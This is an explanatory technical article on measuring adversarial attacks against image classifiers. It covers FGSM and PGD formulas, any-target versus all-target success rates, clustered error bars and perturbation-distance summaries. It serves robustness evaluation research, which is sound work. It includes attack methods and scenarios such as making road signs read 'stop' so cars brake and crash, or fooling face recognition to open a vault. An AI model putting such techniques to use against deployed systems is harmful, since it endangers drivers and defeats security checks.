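# Measuring adversarial attacks that must fool many inputs or reach many classes

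## What an attacker of many inputs or classes wants

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change, called a perturbation, to the input of a machine-learning model so that the model gives a wrong answer. The changed input is called an adversarial example. In the best-known case, reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), an image-recognition network labelled a picture of a panda "gibbon" after researchers added a pattern too faint for a person to notice. Researchers usually score attacks one input at a time, by how often they succeed or how small a perturbation they need. This suits an attacker who cares about one picture better than one who needs a hundred pictures misread, or three faces taken for three different people.

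Most of this work concerns classifiers, which assign each input one class from a fixed list. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes, a neural network classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function then turns the logits into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which can be treated as probabilities, and the network's answer is the class with the highest probability. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so an attacker who wants the answer "stop sign" has to raise the stop-sign logit above every other logit.

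The perturbation has to stay small, and attackers measure its size with a norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value in the input. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values on a scale from 0 to 1. Shifting every value by 8/255 gives an L∞ norm of about 0.031 and an L2 norm of about 1.74, while shifting only one value by that amount gives about 0.031 for both. The norm budget, written ε, is the largest norm an experiment allows. Carlini and Wagner warn that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

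Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, needed only a linear model to explain why changes this small can do harm. Such a model multiplies each of *n* input values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude *m* and the attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε*mn*. The L∞ norm of the perturbation is still ε however large *n* is, so in an image with many thousands of values, invisible changes add up to a large change in the output.

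An untargeted attack aims for any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for one the attacker picked in advance. An attacker with white-box access knows the model's structure and parameters, and one with black-box access knows less. Dong, Fu and colleagues separate three black-box cases in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness on Image Classification*. In the first, the attacker builds a substitute model and hopes that its adversarial examples also fool the target model. In the second, the attacker can query the target model and see its output probabilities. In the third, the attacker sees only the predicted class.

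Most white-box attacks use the gradient of the loss, which gives the direction in which a small change to each input value raises the loss. The loss is large when the model does badly on the correct class *y*. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), introduced by Goodfellow and his co-authors, takes one step: $x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y))$, where θ is the model's parameters. Every input value moves up or down by the full budget ε. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the loss for the wanted class *t* and subtracts the step to lower it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and projects the result back inside the budget after each one: $x^{k+1} = \Pi\big(x^k + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$. PGD takes more computation, roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and usually finds more adversarial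 examples. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from many random points around the same image and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They conjecture that no attack using gradients alone will do much better than PGD.

### Four ways of attacking many

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, ranked attackers' goals by how specific the wrong answer has to be, from lowering the model's confidence to making it assign a given input to a given class. An attacker can meet any of these goals with a single input. "Attacking many" can mean at least four other things, which can't all be measured the same way.

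In the simplest case, the attacker has many inputs and makes a separate perturbation for each. For example, a spammer may alter thousands of emails to get them past a filter, and each one that gets through is useful even if others are blocked. Developers often need many adversarial examples too. In adversarial training, a defence that trains a model on attacked inputs, they may want an adversarial version of every training example. The 2019 review recommends FGSM for such bulk work because it needs only one backward pass through the network. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, 2026) points out that when people produce examples in these quantities, output per unit of time can matter as much as success rate.

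A different attacker has one input and a list of wrong classes, any of which will do. Lin, Lucas and colleagues (2023), in *Group-based Robustness*, imagine someone who wants self-driving cars to brake suddenly so that the cars behind run into them. The attack on a 60 km/h sign succeeds if the car's classifier labels it "stop", "no entry", "no vehicles", or a limit of 20 or 30. The list depends on the sign, with three classes for a 20 km/h sign and seven for a 120 km/h sign. Similarly, students who want to open the teaching staff's gradebook can do so by passing for any teaching assistant or professor, but not for another student.

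The usual tests are a poor measure of this attacker's success. If the classifier reads the 60 sign as 80, an evaluator of untargeted attacks records a success, though no car slows down. If the evaluator instead picks one target at random and the attack misses it, the evaluator records a failure, even if the attack could easily have reached one of the other four classes. How much an untargeted result misleads depends on which classes the fooled inputs land in, and the spread is uneven. In *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning* (2018), untargeted FGSM was run on 1,135 images of a handwritten 1, and the network read 52.4% of them as an 8, 12.3% as a 2 and 9.2% as a 3. An attacker who needed an 8 would have succeeded on about half of the images, compared with about a fifth for one who needed a 2 or a 3.

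The third situation is a bank vault that opens only when a face-recognition system has recognised three different members of staff. Lin and colleagues use it to show a goal that nobody can score one input at a time, because two burglars whom the system takes for the same staff member make only as much progress as one. The burglars may choose who impersonates whom, but they also care about how many attempts they make, since a few failures could set off the alarm.

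In all these cases the attacker can tailor the perturbation to the input. An attacker who sticks a transparent film over a traffic camera's lens can't do this, because the same pattern has to work for every car that drives past. A universal perturbation is meant to work in this way, on inputs the attacker has not seen as well as on those used to make it. *Multi-attacks* (Fort, 2023) studied a variant in which one perturbation sends each of several known images to its own chosen class. For example, the same pattern of pixel changes, added to pictures of a cat, a tortoise and a house, should make the classifier label them as a tree, a plane and a dinosaur. Fort managed this for up to hundreds of images at once. A multi-attack has a stricter requirement for each image than a universal perturbation that only has to cause errors, because each image must be assigned its own chosen class, but it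 does not have to work on images outside the set.

### A table of inputs and targets

These goals are easy to compare in a table with a row for each input and a column for each target class. Each cell stands for an input-target pair, which is one input together with one wrong class that the attacker wants for it. The small table below covers the traffic case, with invented numbers and a perturbation budget of 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Each cell lists, in order, whether the attack succeeds within that budget, the size of the smallest successful perturbation it finds when no budget applies, and the number of passes through the model it uses within the budget before it succeeds or the attacker gives up at 200.

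| Input | "Stop" | "No entry" | "20 km/h" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h sign | yes; 4/255; 30 | yes; 7/255; 80 | yes; 3/255; 20 |
| 80 km/h sign | no; 12/255; 200 | no; 10/255; 200 | yes; 5/255; 40 |
| 120 km/h sign | no; 15/255; 200 | no; 11/255; 200 | yes; 8/255; 100 |

Every measure of an attack on many inputs or classes reduces such a table to a number, and that number depends heavily on the method. The attack succeeds in five of the nine cells, a rate of 56%. If the attacker needs each sign to reach any one of the three classes, the rate is 100%, because every row has at least one "yes". If the attacker must be able to send a sign to every class on the list, with a fresh perturbation for each, the rate is 33%, because only the 60 km/h sign reaches all three. For a single target class, the rate is the share of "yes" cells in its column, which is 33% for "stop" and 100% for "20 km/h".

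In the vault example, the rows are three burglars and the columns are three employees. If the system checks one face at a time and lets the same person return, the burglar in the top row can impersonate all three employees and open the vault. If all three burglars must stand in front of the camera together, the vault stays shut, because the burglars in the lower two rows can impersonate only the same employee. Both versions have five "yes" cells, so the outcome depends on where the successes are in the table, not on how many there are.

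The perturbation sizes allow as much choice. Carlini and Wagner report targeted attacks against the easiest wrong class for each input, the hardest, and one drawn at random. Averaged over the three signs, the easiest class needs 5.3/255, a random class needs 8.3/255 on average, and the hardest needs 11.3/255. The first figure is well inside the budget and the other two are outside it. Carlini and Wagner also describe an untargeted attack as a quicker and often less accurate substitute for attacking every class and keeping the closest result. In the table, the closest result is the smallest entry in a row, provided the columns include every wrong class.

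Filling all nine cells takes 1,070 passes and yields five successes, or 214 passes per success. With the same attack and model, an attacker who knew in advance to try only the "20 km/h" column would have needed 160 passes for three successes, or about 53 per success.

The fourth goal needs its own table, because each of the nine cells above comes from a separate perturbation. A single fixed perturbation produces one altered version of each sign, and the model gives that version one answer, so each row can hold at most one success. The original table can still help rule out some shared perturbations. If no perturbation within the budget can turn the 120 km/h sign into "stop", no shared perturbation can either. But three successes in the original "20 km/h" column do not imply that one perturbation would work on all three signs.

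Papernot and colleagues filled in a table of this kind by trying to turn each of 30,000 images of handwritten digits into all nine other digits, which gave 270,000 input-target pairs. They allowed changes to at most 14.5% of the pixels and succeeded on 97.1% of the pairs, taking less than a second on each. Successful attacks changed 4.02% of the pixels on average. For the 10,000 images from the test set, they then merged the rows of each digit to produce one grid of success rates and another of average distortion. The rows showed that images of 0, 2 and 8 were hard to turn into other digits, while images of 1, 7 and 9 were easy. The columns showed that 1 and 7 were the hardest digits to produce. The overall success rate doesn't show these differences, such as that a 1 was easy to turn into another digit but hard to produce from one. The merged grid, in turn, can't show whether the failures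 for a digit fall on the same few images for every target or on different images for each.

### Measuring the model or measuring the attack

Each cell depends on both the model and the attack, and people use the same number to judge either. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) treats a higher success rate as evidence of a less robust model, while the designer of a new attack would cite it as evidence of a good attack. Dong and colleagues plot success rate against norm budget and use the same curve to assess both the classifier's robustness and the attack's effectiveness.

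A weak attack can make a network look safer than it is. Papernot and colleagues succeeded 97.1% of the time when they raised the intensity of pixels, but only 64.7% of the time when they lowered it on the same network. Carlini and Wagner found a more serious case in defensive distillation, a defence that had cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5% and so looked very robust. Their own attacks found adversarial examples for every image they tried on distilled networks.

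Mądry and colleagues' formula for the defender's problem shows where the two readings part:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker works on the inner part, searching the allowed set *S* for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most, while the defender adjusts the parameters in the outer part to keep that worst loss low on average. Robustness depends on the true maximum, but an attack returns only the best perturbation it found, and Mądry and colleagues concede that one can never be certain it was the worst possible. Failed attacks can therefore make a model look more robust than it is, and only a proof can guarantee a minimum level of robustness.

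The effort an attack takes also matters differently in the two cases. Someone measuring a model's robustness can attack every cell of the table, as Lin and colleagues do for their traffic signs by running a separate targeted attack for each class on the list. An attacker who gets only a few tries before an alarm goes off cannot attack them all. Dong and colleagues compare a defence that fails after 10 iterations of an attack with one that fails after 100. Both models have a worst-case accuracy of zero, but the second takes ten times as many iterations to break.

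To compare two attacks fairly, an evaluator therefore needs to use the same model, inputs, targets and budget. Comparing two models fairly requires running the same attack on both, as strong as the evaluator can make it. Even then, one setting may not be enough. Dong and colleagues tested 16 models, most of them with defences, and found that changing the norm budget or the number of iterations could change which of two defences looked more robust against an attack.

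## Success rates counted by input and by target class

The attack success rate (ASR) at a norm budget is the share of attacked inputs on which an attack succeeds while staying inside that budget. Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, score each attack as a yes or a no and take the average. Written out for an untargeted attack, this is

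$$\mathrm{ASR}(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[f(x+\delta)\neq y\big],\qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon$$

where *f* is the classifier, *D* is the set of attacked inputs *x* with their correct classes *y*, and δ is the perturbation that the attack returns for *x*. The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 when the condition in brackets holds and for 0 otherwise. To use the formula, an evaluator has to decide which inputs belong in *D* and, if the attack is targeted, which wrong class to ask for.

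### Which inputs count

Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack makes it misclassify 600 of those 800. On 50 of the other 200 images, the attack changes the answer from one wrong class to another. Liu and colleagues keep only correctly classified inputs in *D*, which gives 600 out of 800, or 75%. If *D* holds all 1,000 images and any wrong answer counts as a success, the model's 200 existing errors count too, and the rate is 80%. If success means any change in the model's answer, the rate is 650 out of 1,000, or 65%.

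All three conventions appear in recent work. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) uses only images that the detector first got right, and calls this standard because it separates the attack's effect from the detector's existing errors. *SAIPAS* (2025), on radar images, does the same. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) divide by all inputs. *RobustBlack* (2024) counts changed answers. The choice matters most for weak attacks. On the model above, an attack that did nothing would score 20% if the evaluator divided by all inputs and counted every error, but zero under the other two conventions.

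Robust accuracy is the share of all inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack, here 200 out of 1,000, or 20%. It equals clean accuracy (accuracy without an attack) times (1 − correct-only ASR), which here is 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. Clean accuracy is the same for two attacks on the same model and images, so the attack with the higher correct-only ASR leaves the lower robust accuracy.

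Two models can rank in opposite orders by ASR and by robust accuracy. A model with 95% clean accuracy and an ASR of 40% keeps a robust accuracy of 57%, while one with 70% clean accuracy and an ASR of 25% keeps only 52.5%. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, found a similar trade-off between classifiers trained on small and large versions of the same pictures. The low-resolution models were usually less accurate on clean images, but fooling them took larger perturbations. At very small perturbations, the high-resolution models could still be more accurate overall.

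Correct-only rates can be misleading when used to compare models. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark of decision models for text and images, computes each model's rate only on the samples that model got right, so two models' rates can come from different samples. A weak model may get the most easily attacked samples wrong, which excludes them from its rate. An evaluator can avoid this by attacking only inputs that every model classifies correctly.

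### The easiest, the hardest and a random target

For a targeted attack, the condition in the formula becomes $f(x+\delta)=t$, and the result depends on how the target class *t* is chosen. Carlini and Wagner call the easiest target the best case, a random target the average case and the hardest target the worst case. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images in ten classes, FGSM succeeded on 99% of images in the best case, 51% in the average case and 1% in the worst case. An iterative version succeeded on every image in all three cases. They didn't limit the size of the perturbation in this experiment, so FGSM's failures come from taking only a single step.

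Carlini and Wagner also attacked 1,000 images from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They used only images that the network had classified correctly, because a misclassified image needs no change to land in a wrong class and would have made the best case look easier than it was. Finding the true best and worst cases for one image takes 999 attempts, one for each wrong class, so they tried 100 randomly chosen classes instead.

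A random sample of target classes gives a fair estimate of the average success rate, but it underestimates the best-case rate and overestimates the worst-case rate. If an attack can reach only five of the 999 wrong classes, a random 100 will miss all five about 59% of the time, and the image will look safe. The sample is just as likely to miss the only five classes an attack can't reach, and the attack will then seem able to reach every class.

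Many studies try only one target per image. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) drew a random target for each of 1,000 ImageNet images and succeeded on 99.2% within an L∞ budget of 0.05. If the attack can reach *r* of the 999 wrong classes for some image, a random target succeeds with probability *r*/999, and the ASR estimates the average of these fractions across images. It doesn't measure the best or worst case over targets. If every image had eight classes that the attack could never reach, the expected ASR would still be 99.2%, but the worst-case rate would be zero. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a benchmark of transfer attacks, uses 1,000 images, each with one target label. Testing every attack on the same pairs makes the comparison fair, but one target per image can't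 show how many classes an attack could reach from that image.

"Worst case" can also mean the target class that is most difficult over a whole set of images. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues compute a separate ASR for each target class, over all images that neither belong to that class nor are already classified as it. They report the average over classes and the result for the most difficult class. On 64 by 64 pixel pictures of vegetable seeds, a 90% ASR required a mean squared change 3.8 times that of an untargeted attack when averaged over target classes, and 6.3 times for the most difficult class. At 400 by 400 pixels, the ratios fell to about 2.3 and 3.2. Carlini and Wagner instead find the most difficult class for each image separately. Their version is stricter, because an attack that can move an image into every class can also move it into the class that is most difficult overall.

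### Any-target, pairwise and all-target success

Let $s_{ij}$ be 1 if the attack can drive input *i* to target *j* within the budget, and 0 if not. For *N* inputs and a list of *K* targets, the three rates worked out earlier for the traffic signs are

$$\text{any-target}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \max_j s_{ij},\qquad \text{pairwise}=\frac{1}{NK}\sum_i\sum_j s_{ij},\qquad \text{all-target}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \min_j s_{ij}$$

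If the list contains every wrong class, these are Carlini and Wagner's best, average and worst cases. The invented results below show how much they can differ.

| Image | Dog | Deer | Frog | Ship | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | yes | yes | yes | no | 3 |
| Cat 2 | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Horse | yes | no | no | no | 1 |
| Aeroplane | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| Truck | no | no | no | no | 0 |

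Four of the five images reach at least one target, so the any-target rate is 80%. The attack succeeds on six of the 20 input-target pairs, a pairwise rate of 30%. No image reaches all four targets, so the all-target rate is 0%. The pairwise rate is never below the all-target rate or above the any-target rate, but it doesn't determine either one. Six successes in a table of this size could give an any-target rate anywhere from 40% to 100%.

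Pairwise rates also depend on how the evaluator averages. *DecisionRobust* reports one rate that counts a sample as fooled if any attacked variant of it succeeds and another that pools all the variants. The samples don't all need the same number of variants, so those with more variants count more in the pooled rate. Suppose nine of one sample's ten variants succeed and both of another's two fail. Pooling gives 9 out of 12, or 75%, while averaging the two samples' own rates gives 45%. Pooling across target classes likewise gives more weight to inputs with more eligible targets.

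Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that how a study combines individual outcomes determines what its ASR estimates. They write about jailbreaking, in which attackers try to make a generative AI system comply with harmful requests. They liken some published comparisons to comparing the two-year survival rate for one medical treatment with the three-year rate for another. Comparing one attack's any-target rate with another's pairwise rate is the same kind of mistake.

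### Counting the classes an image can reach

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) published more of the table than most. Their attack changes one pixel and needs only the model's output probabilities. It starts with 400 candidate changes, each a position and a colour. In each of up to 100 rounds, it combines the candidates into 400 new ones, and each new candidate replaces its parent if it scores better. They ran the attack on 500 images from a noisy version of CIFAR-10, targeting all nine wrong classes for each image. They counted an untargeted success for an image if at least one of its nine attempts worked.

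| Network | Pairwise rate | Any-target rate | Any-target rate if pairs were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 19.82% | 68.71% | 86% |
| Network in Network | 23.15% | 72.85% | 91% |
| VGG16 | 17.09% | 63.53% | 81% |

The last column is calculated from the pairwise rate. If each attempt on AllConv succeeded independently with probability 0.1982, all nine would fail on about 14% of images and the attack would fool the other 86%. It fooled far fewer, so the successes must be concentrated on some images, while on others the attack fails for all nine targets.

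Su and colleagues also counted how many images reached each number of target classes, from zero to nine. A fair number reached two, three or four, and one picture of a dog reached all nine. The average was about two, but this is roughly nine times the pairwise rate, so it adds no new information. The full counts show how success was spread across images, which a single rate hides, since an average of two could mean two reachable classes for every image or nine for a few and none for the rest.

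When Su and colleagues allowed three pixels instead of one on AllConv, the pairwise rate doubled to 40.57%, while the any-target rate rose only to 86.53%. Many of the new successes must have been additional target classes for images that the one-pixel attack could already fool. An evaluator who looked only at the any-target rate would miss most of the improvement.

The other count, of successes for each pair of original and target class, shows which class changes the attack achieves most often. The attack turned cats into dogs far more easily than into cars. The counts were roughly symmetric, so a class that was easy to leave was usually also easy to reach. Ships were an exception on Network in Network, where the attack could often turn a ship into something else but seldom turned anything into a ship. The exceptions differed between networks, so an attacker can't rely on finding the same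 ones on another network.

Su and colleagues repeated the test on 300 images from the original CIFAR-10, this time using only images that the networks classified correctly. VGG16 had a higher pairwise rate than Network in Network, 6.00% against 4.93%, but a lower any-target rate, 30.33% against 32.00%. Which network looks more vulnerable depends on the measure, although the any-target gap is only five images and could be chance. Both any-target rates were less than half of those on the noisy images. That drop can't be attributed entirely to counting only correctly classified images, because the images were also cleaner, the search was shorter and some of the networks had changed slightly.

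Untargeted attacks can favour a few classes even more strongly. *Almost for Free* (2026) tested an attack that passes ImageNet pictures through an image filter. With the weaker of two distortions, 39.1% of successful attacks made the network classify the picture as "window screen", compared with 0.1% if they had been spread evenly over the 1,000 classes. With the stronger distortion, the most common class was "swing", at 20.1%, and none of the top five classes were the same as before. A class that is easy to reach with one distortion budget may therefore not be easy to reach with another.

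*CUBA* (2025), about an attack that plants a weakness in the model during training, proposes a single number for this. Its Dispersibility Score is

$$DS = 1-\sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{j=1}^{H}\Big(p_j-\frac{1}{H}\Big)^2}$$

where *H* is the number of target classes and $p_j$ is the share of successes that land in class *j*. A perfectly even spread scores 1. The trouble is the other end of the scale. If every success lands in one class, the score is 0.70 with ten classes but 0.97 with 1,000, which looks almost even. The score is therefore only useful for comparing attacks on lists of the same length, and on long lists the share of the most common class is easier to read.

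### Equal pairwise rates, different attacks

Three hypothetical attacks each try to send 100 inputs to each of ten target classes, which gives 1,000 input-target pairs. The "one-class" attack sends every input to the same class and never reaches the other nine. The "weak-input" attack sends ten of the inputs to all ten classes and fails on the other 90. The "scattered" attack sends each input to only one class, and each class receives ten inputs. Each attack succeeds on 100 of the 1,000 pairs.

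| Attack | Pairwise | Any-target | All-target | Easiest single class | Hardest single class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-class | 10% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Weak-input | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Scattered | 10% | 100% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

If a test picked one random target per input, the expected success rate would be 10% for all three attacks. A spammer who only needs each email to get a wrong label would do far better with the one-class attack or the scattered one. An attacker who must get one input classified as whatever class a customer requests needs the weak-input attack and has to know which ten inputs are weak.

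The success rate for each target class distinguishes the one-class attack from the scattered one, which the any-target, pairwise and all-target rates can't do. The difference matters to anyone who needs particular classes or several different ones, because the one-class attack always reaches the easy class and never reaches the other nine. A report on many inputs and targets therefore ideally gives the rate for each target class and the number of classes reached by each input. Even these figures may leave out some of the evidence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, for example, computed full grids of source and target classes but omitted them for lack of space.

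### Why 1,000 pairs are not 1,000 trials

With 100 successes in 1,000 pairs, the usual formula for independent trials gives a standard error of $\sqrt{0.1\times0.9/1000}$, or 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% confidence interval from about 8% to 12%. This interval is far too narrow for the weak-input attack. Once the attack has succeeded on one target for an input, the other nine results are certain, so the evaluator has in effect observed only 100 inputs, ten of them weak. Another sample of 100 inputs might easily contain six weak ones, or 15.

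Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such cases, here with one cluster per input. If $\bar{s}$ is the pairwise rate, the large-sample formula for this table is

$$SE=\frac{1}{NK}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{K}(s_{ij}-\bar{s})\Big)^2}$$

For the weak-input attack, the standard error is 3 percentage points, about three times the naive figure. Miller found a similar gap in real language-model data. The clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. The size of the correction depends on how strongly the results within a cluster are correlated.

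Resampling whole inputs gives an interval without a formula. The evaluator draws 100 inputs at random from the original 100, with repeats allowed, and keeps all ten results for each drawn input. They recalculate the rate, repeat the process a few thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the rates. For the weak-input attack, this range is about 5% to 16%. The method works equally well for the any-target rate or the rate for one class. *SPARC* (2026), on matching images with text, uses 5,000 resamples and recounts both the successes and the eligible cases in each one. The recount matters for any ASR whose denominator depends on which inputs the model got right before the attack.

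Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, argue that whether to cluster standard errors depends on how researchers drew their sample or designed their experiment. If an evaluator samples images and attacks the same fixed list of classes on each, the image is the natural unit to resample. If they also draw the classes at random to represent a longer list, the success rate could also vary with the classes drawn, and resampling only images will miss that uncertainty.

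Papers from 2025 and 2026 vary in how they handle statistical uncertainty. *ARMOR++* (2026) runs each attack on deepfake detectors with three random seeds, takes the majority result for each image, and bases its interval on the number of images instead of three times that number. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) resamples images together with all their repetitions, and notes that treating repetitions as independent would make the intervals too narrow. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) answers "No" to the checklist question about error bars and statistical significance.

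Resampling can also understate uncertainty. The one-class attack succeeds once on every input, so every resample gives a pairwise rate of 10% and the interval has zero width. Yet 100 successes on 100 inputs don't prove that the attack will succeed on the next input. A one-sided 95% Clopper–Pearson bound, an exact limit for yes-or-no data that *ARMOR++* also uses, would allow a true success rate for that class as low as 97%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues more broadly against standard error formulas for samples smaller than a few hundred, and finds that they also fail for small sets of clustered questions.

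An evaluator with 1,000 attempts can attack 1,000 inputs with one random target each, or 100 inputs with ten targets each. The first design gives a pairwise rate with a standard error of about 0.95 points, however strongly an input's results for different targets are related. The second can give a standard error three times as large, but testing every target on each input is the only way to measure the any-target rate, the all-target rate and the number of classes reached.

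When two attacks run on the same inputs, the evaluator should calculate the difference between their success rates within each resample. Inputs that are hard for one attack are often hard for the other, and Miller shows that this correlation makes the estimated difference more precise than a comparison of two separate averages.

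## Perturbation size and norm budgets

Every success rate so far depends on a norm budget that the evaluator chose in advance. Many attacks have no budget and look instead for the smallest perturbation that works. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, divide gradient-based attacks into two families on this basis. A fixed-budget attack, such as PGD, makes the model's error as large as possible within ε. A minimum-norm attack, such as Carlini and Wagner's, makes the perturbation as small as possible while keeping the model's answer wrong:

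$$\text{fixed budget: }\ \max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,y)\qquad\qquad \text{minimum norm: }\ \min_{\delta}\|\delta\|\ \text{ subject to }\ f(x+\delta)\neq y$$

The second problem is more general and harder to solve. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) point out in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that solving it also solves the first for every ε, because an attack can succeed within a budget only if the smallest successful perturbation fits inside it.

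An evaluator can find a minimum distance with a fixed-budget attack by running it at several budgets. *AttackBench* doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success until it has one success and one failure, then narrows the gap by binary search. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (2019) ran fixed-budget attacks at several preset sizes and kept the smallest that worked for each image, but it notes that a fair comparison between fixed-budget and minimum-distance attacks is difficult to define. Either kind of attack gives a distance *d*(*x*) for each input, which is an upper bound on the true minimum.

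### Averaging distances when some attacks fail

Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019), in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, describe the usual practice. Researchers typically report a success rate within a budget for L∞ attacks. For attacks that minimise the L2, L1 or L0 norm, the median distance over all tested inputs is more natural. (The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L0 norm counts how many values changed.)

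A failed attack has no distance to include in a mean or median. The hypothetical results below are for three attacks on five correctly classified images, with L∞ distances in units of 1/255.

| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Best of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | fails | 6 |
| 5 | 16 | 8 | fails | 8 |

Attack A does better than attack C on every image. But if the evaluator averages over successes alone, C has a mean of 3, B 5.4 and A 6.8, which puts C first. Images 4 and 5 raise the averages of A and B but don't count toward C's, because C fails on them. Using the median over successes doesn't solve this, because A and C both get 3.

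Some published papers summarize perturbation size over successful attacks only. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) reports the average norm over correctly classified points on which the attack succeeded. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) takes medians over successful perturbations but computes success rates over all correctly classified images. These figures are comparable across attacks only when the attacks succeed on the same or nearly the same inputs.

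There are three obvious repairs, and each has a cost:

- The evaluator can average over images that every attack fooled. This gives A 2, C 3 and B 4.3, but it drops the two hard images, on which B is by far the best.
- They can count a failure as an infinite distance. C's mean is then infinite, but the medians are still usable: 3 for A, 4 for C and 5 for B.
- They can cap every distance, counting a failure as the cap. With a cap of 20, the means are 5.4 for B, 6.8 for A and 9.8 for C. With a cap of 8, they are 4.4 for A, 5.0 for C and 5.4 for B, so B drops from first to last.

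The median with failures counted as infinite is probably the best single number of these, and Rony and colleagues use it. It has no finite value if the attack fails on more than half the inputs. Rony and colleagues left it blank for Carlini and Wagner's attack on images of handwritten digits because, on one network, the attack succeeded on only 3% of the images.

The median also doesn't measure how an attack performs on the harder half of the inputs. On ImageNet, Rony and colleagues compared their L1 attack, ALMA, with FMN, giving each 1,000 iterations. FMN had a median distance of 7.58 and succeeded on 93.93% of images, while ALMA had a median of 12.10 and succeeded on all of them. Each figure is a geometric mean over three networks. FMN is the better choice for making small changes to a typical image, but ALMA is better if the attack must succeed on every image. FMN's median would be the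 same whether the images it missed needed only slightly more distortion or could not be made to fool the model at all.

Inputs that the model already gets wrong have a distance of zero, which lowers the median. If a model is 70% accurate, 30% of the distances are zero. The median is then the distance needed to fool another 20% of the inputs, or about 29% of those the model classified correctly. A less accurate model therefore tends to have a smaller median distance even if its correct answers are just as hard to change.

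### The robustness curve

A plot of robust accuracy against the budget keeps much more of this information. If misclassified inputs have a distance of zero and failures an infinite one, the height of the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\mathbb{1}\big[d(x)>\varepsilon\big]$$

The curve starts at the clean accuracy, $\rho(0)$, and steps down each time the budget reaches another input's distance. For the three attacks above it has these heights:

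| Budget (1/255) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 100% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Attack B | 100% | 100% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack C | 100% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The success rate at a given budget is one minus the height of this curve at that budget. At 8/255, A leaves 40% robust accuracy, so its ASR is 60%. The median distance is the smallest budget at which the curve falls to 50% or below. The mean distance is the area under the curve, because each input *x* adds 1/|*D*| to the curve's height up to budget *d*(*x*) and so contributes *d*(*x*)/|*D*| to the area. If the evaluator stops measuring at some budget ε₀, the area is the mean with every distance capped at ε₀.

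The curves for A and B cross at 5/255. A is stronger below that budget, and B is stronger from 6/255 until A catches up at 16/255. A has the better median and B has the better full mean, so an evaluator who reports only one of these numbers also chooses which attack ranks higher.

The same thing happens in practice, though often with small margins. Dong and colleagues report both measures for attacks built on a substitute model and tested on an ensemble defence called ADP. The basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start, had a smaller median distance than a version with momentum (0.048 against 0.050). At 8/255, however, the momentum version reduced accuracy further, to 70.4% against 71.4%. The reversals they found between defences are also crossings. Under white-box attacks, TRADES, an adversarially trained network, was more accurate than another such network at ε = 0.05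 but less accurate at 0.15.

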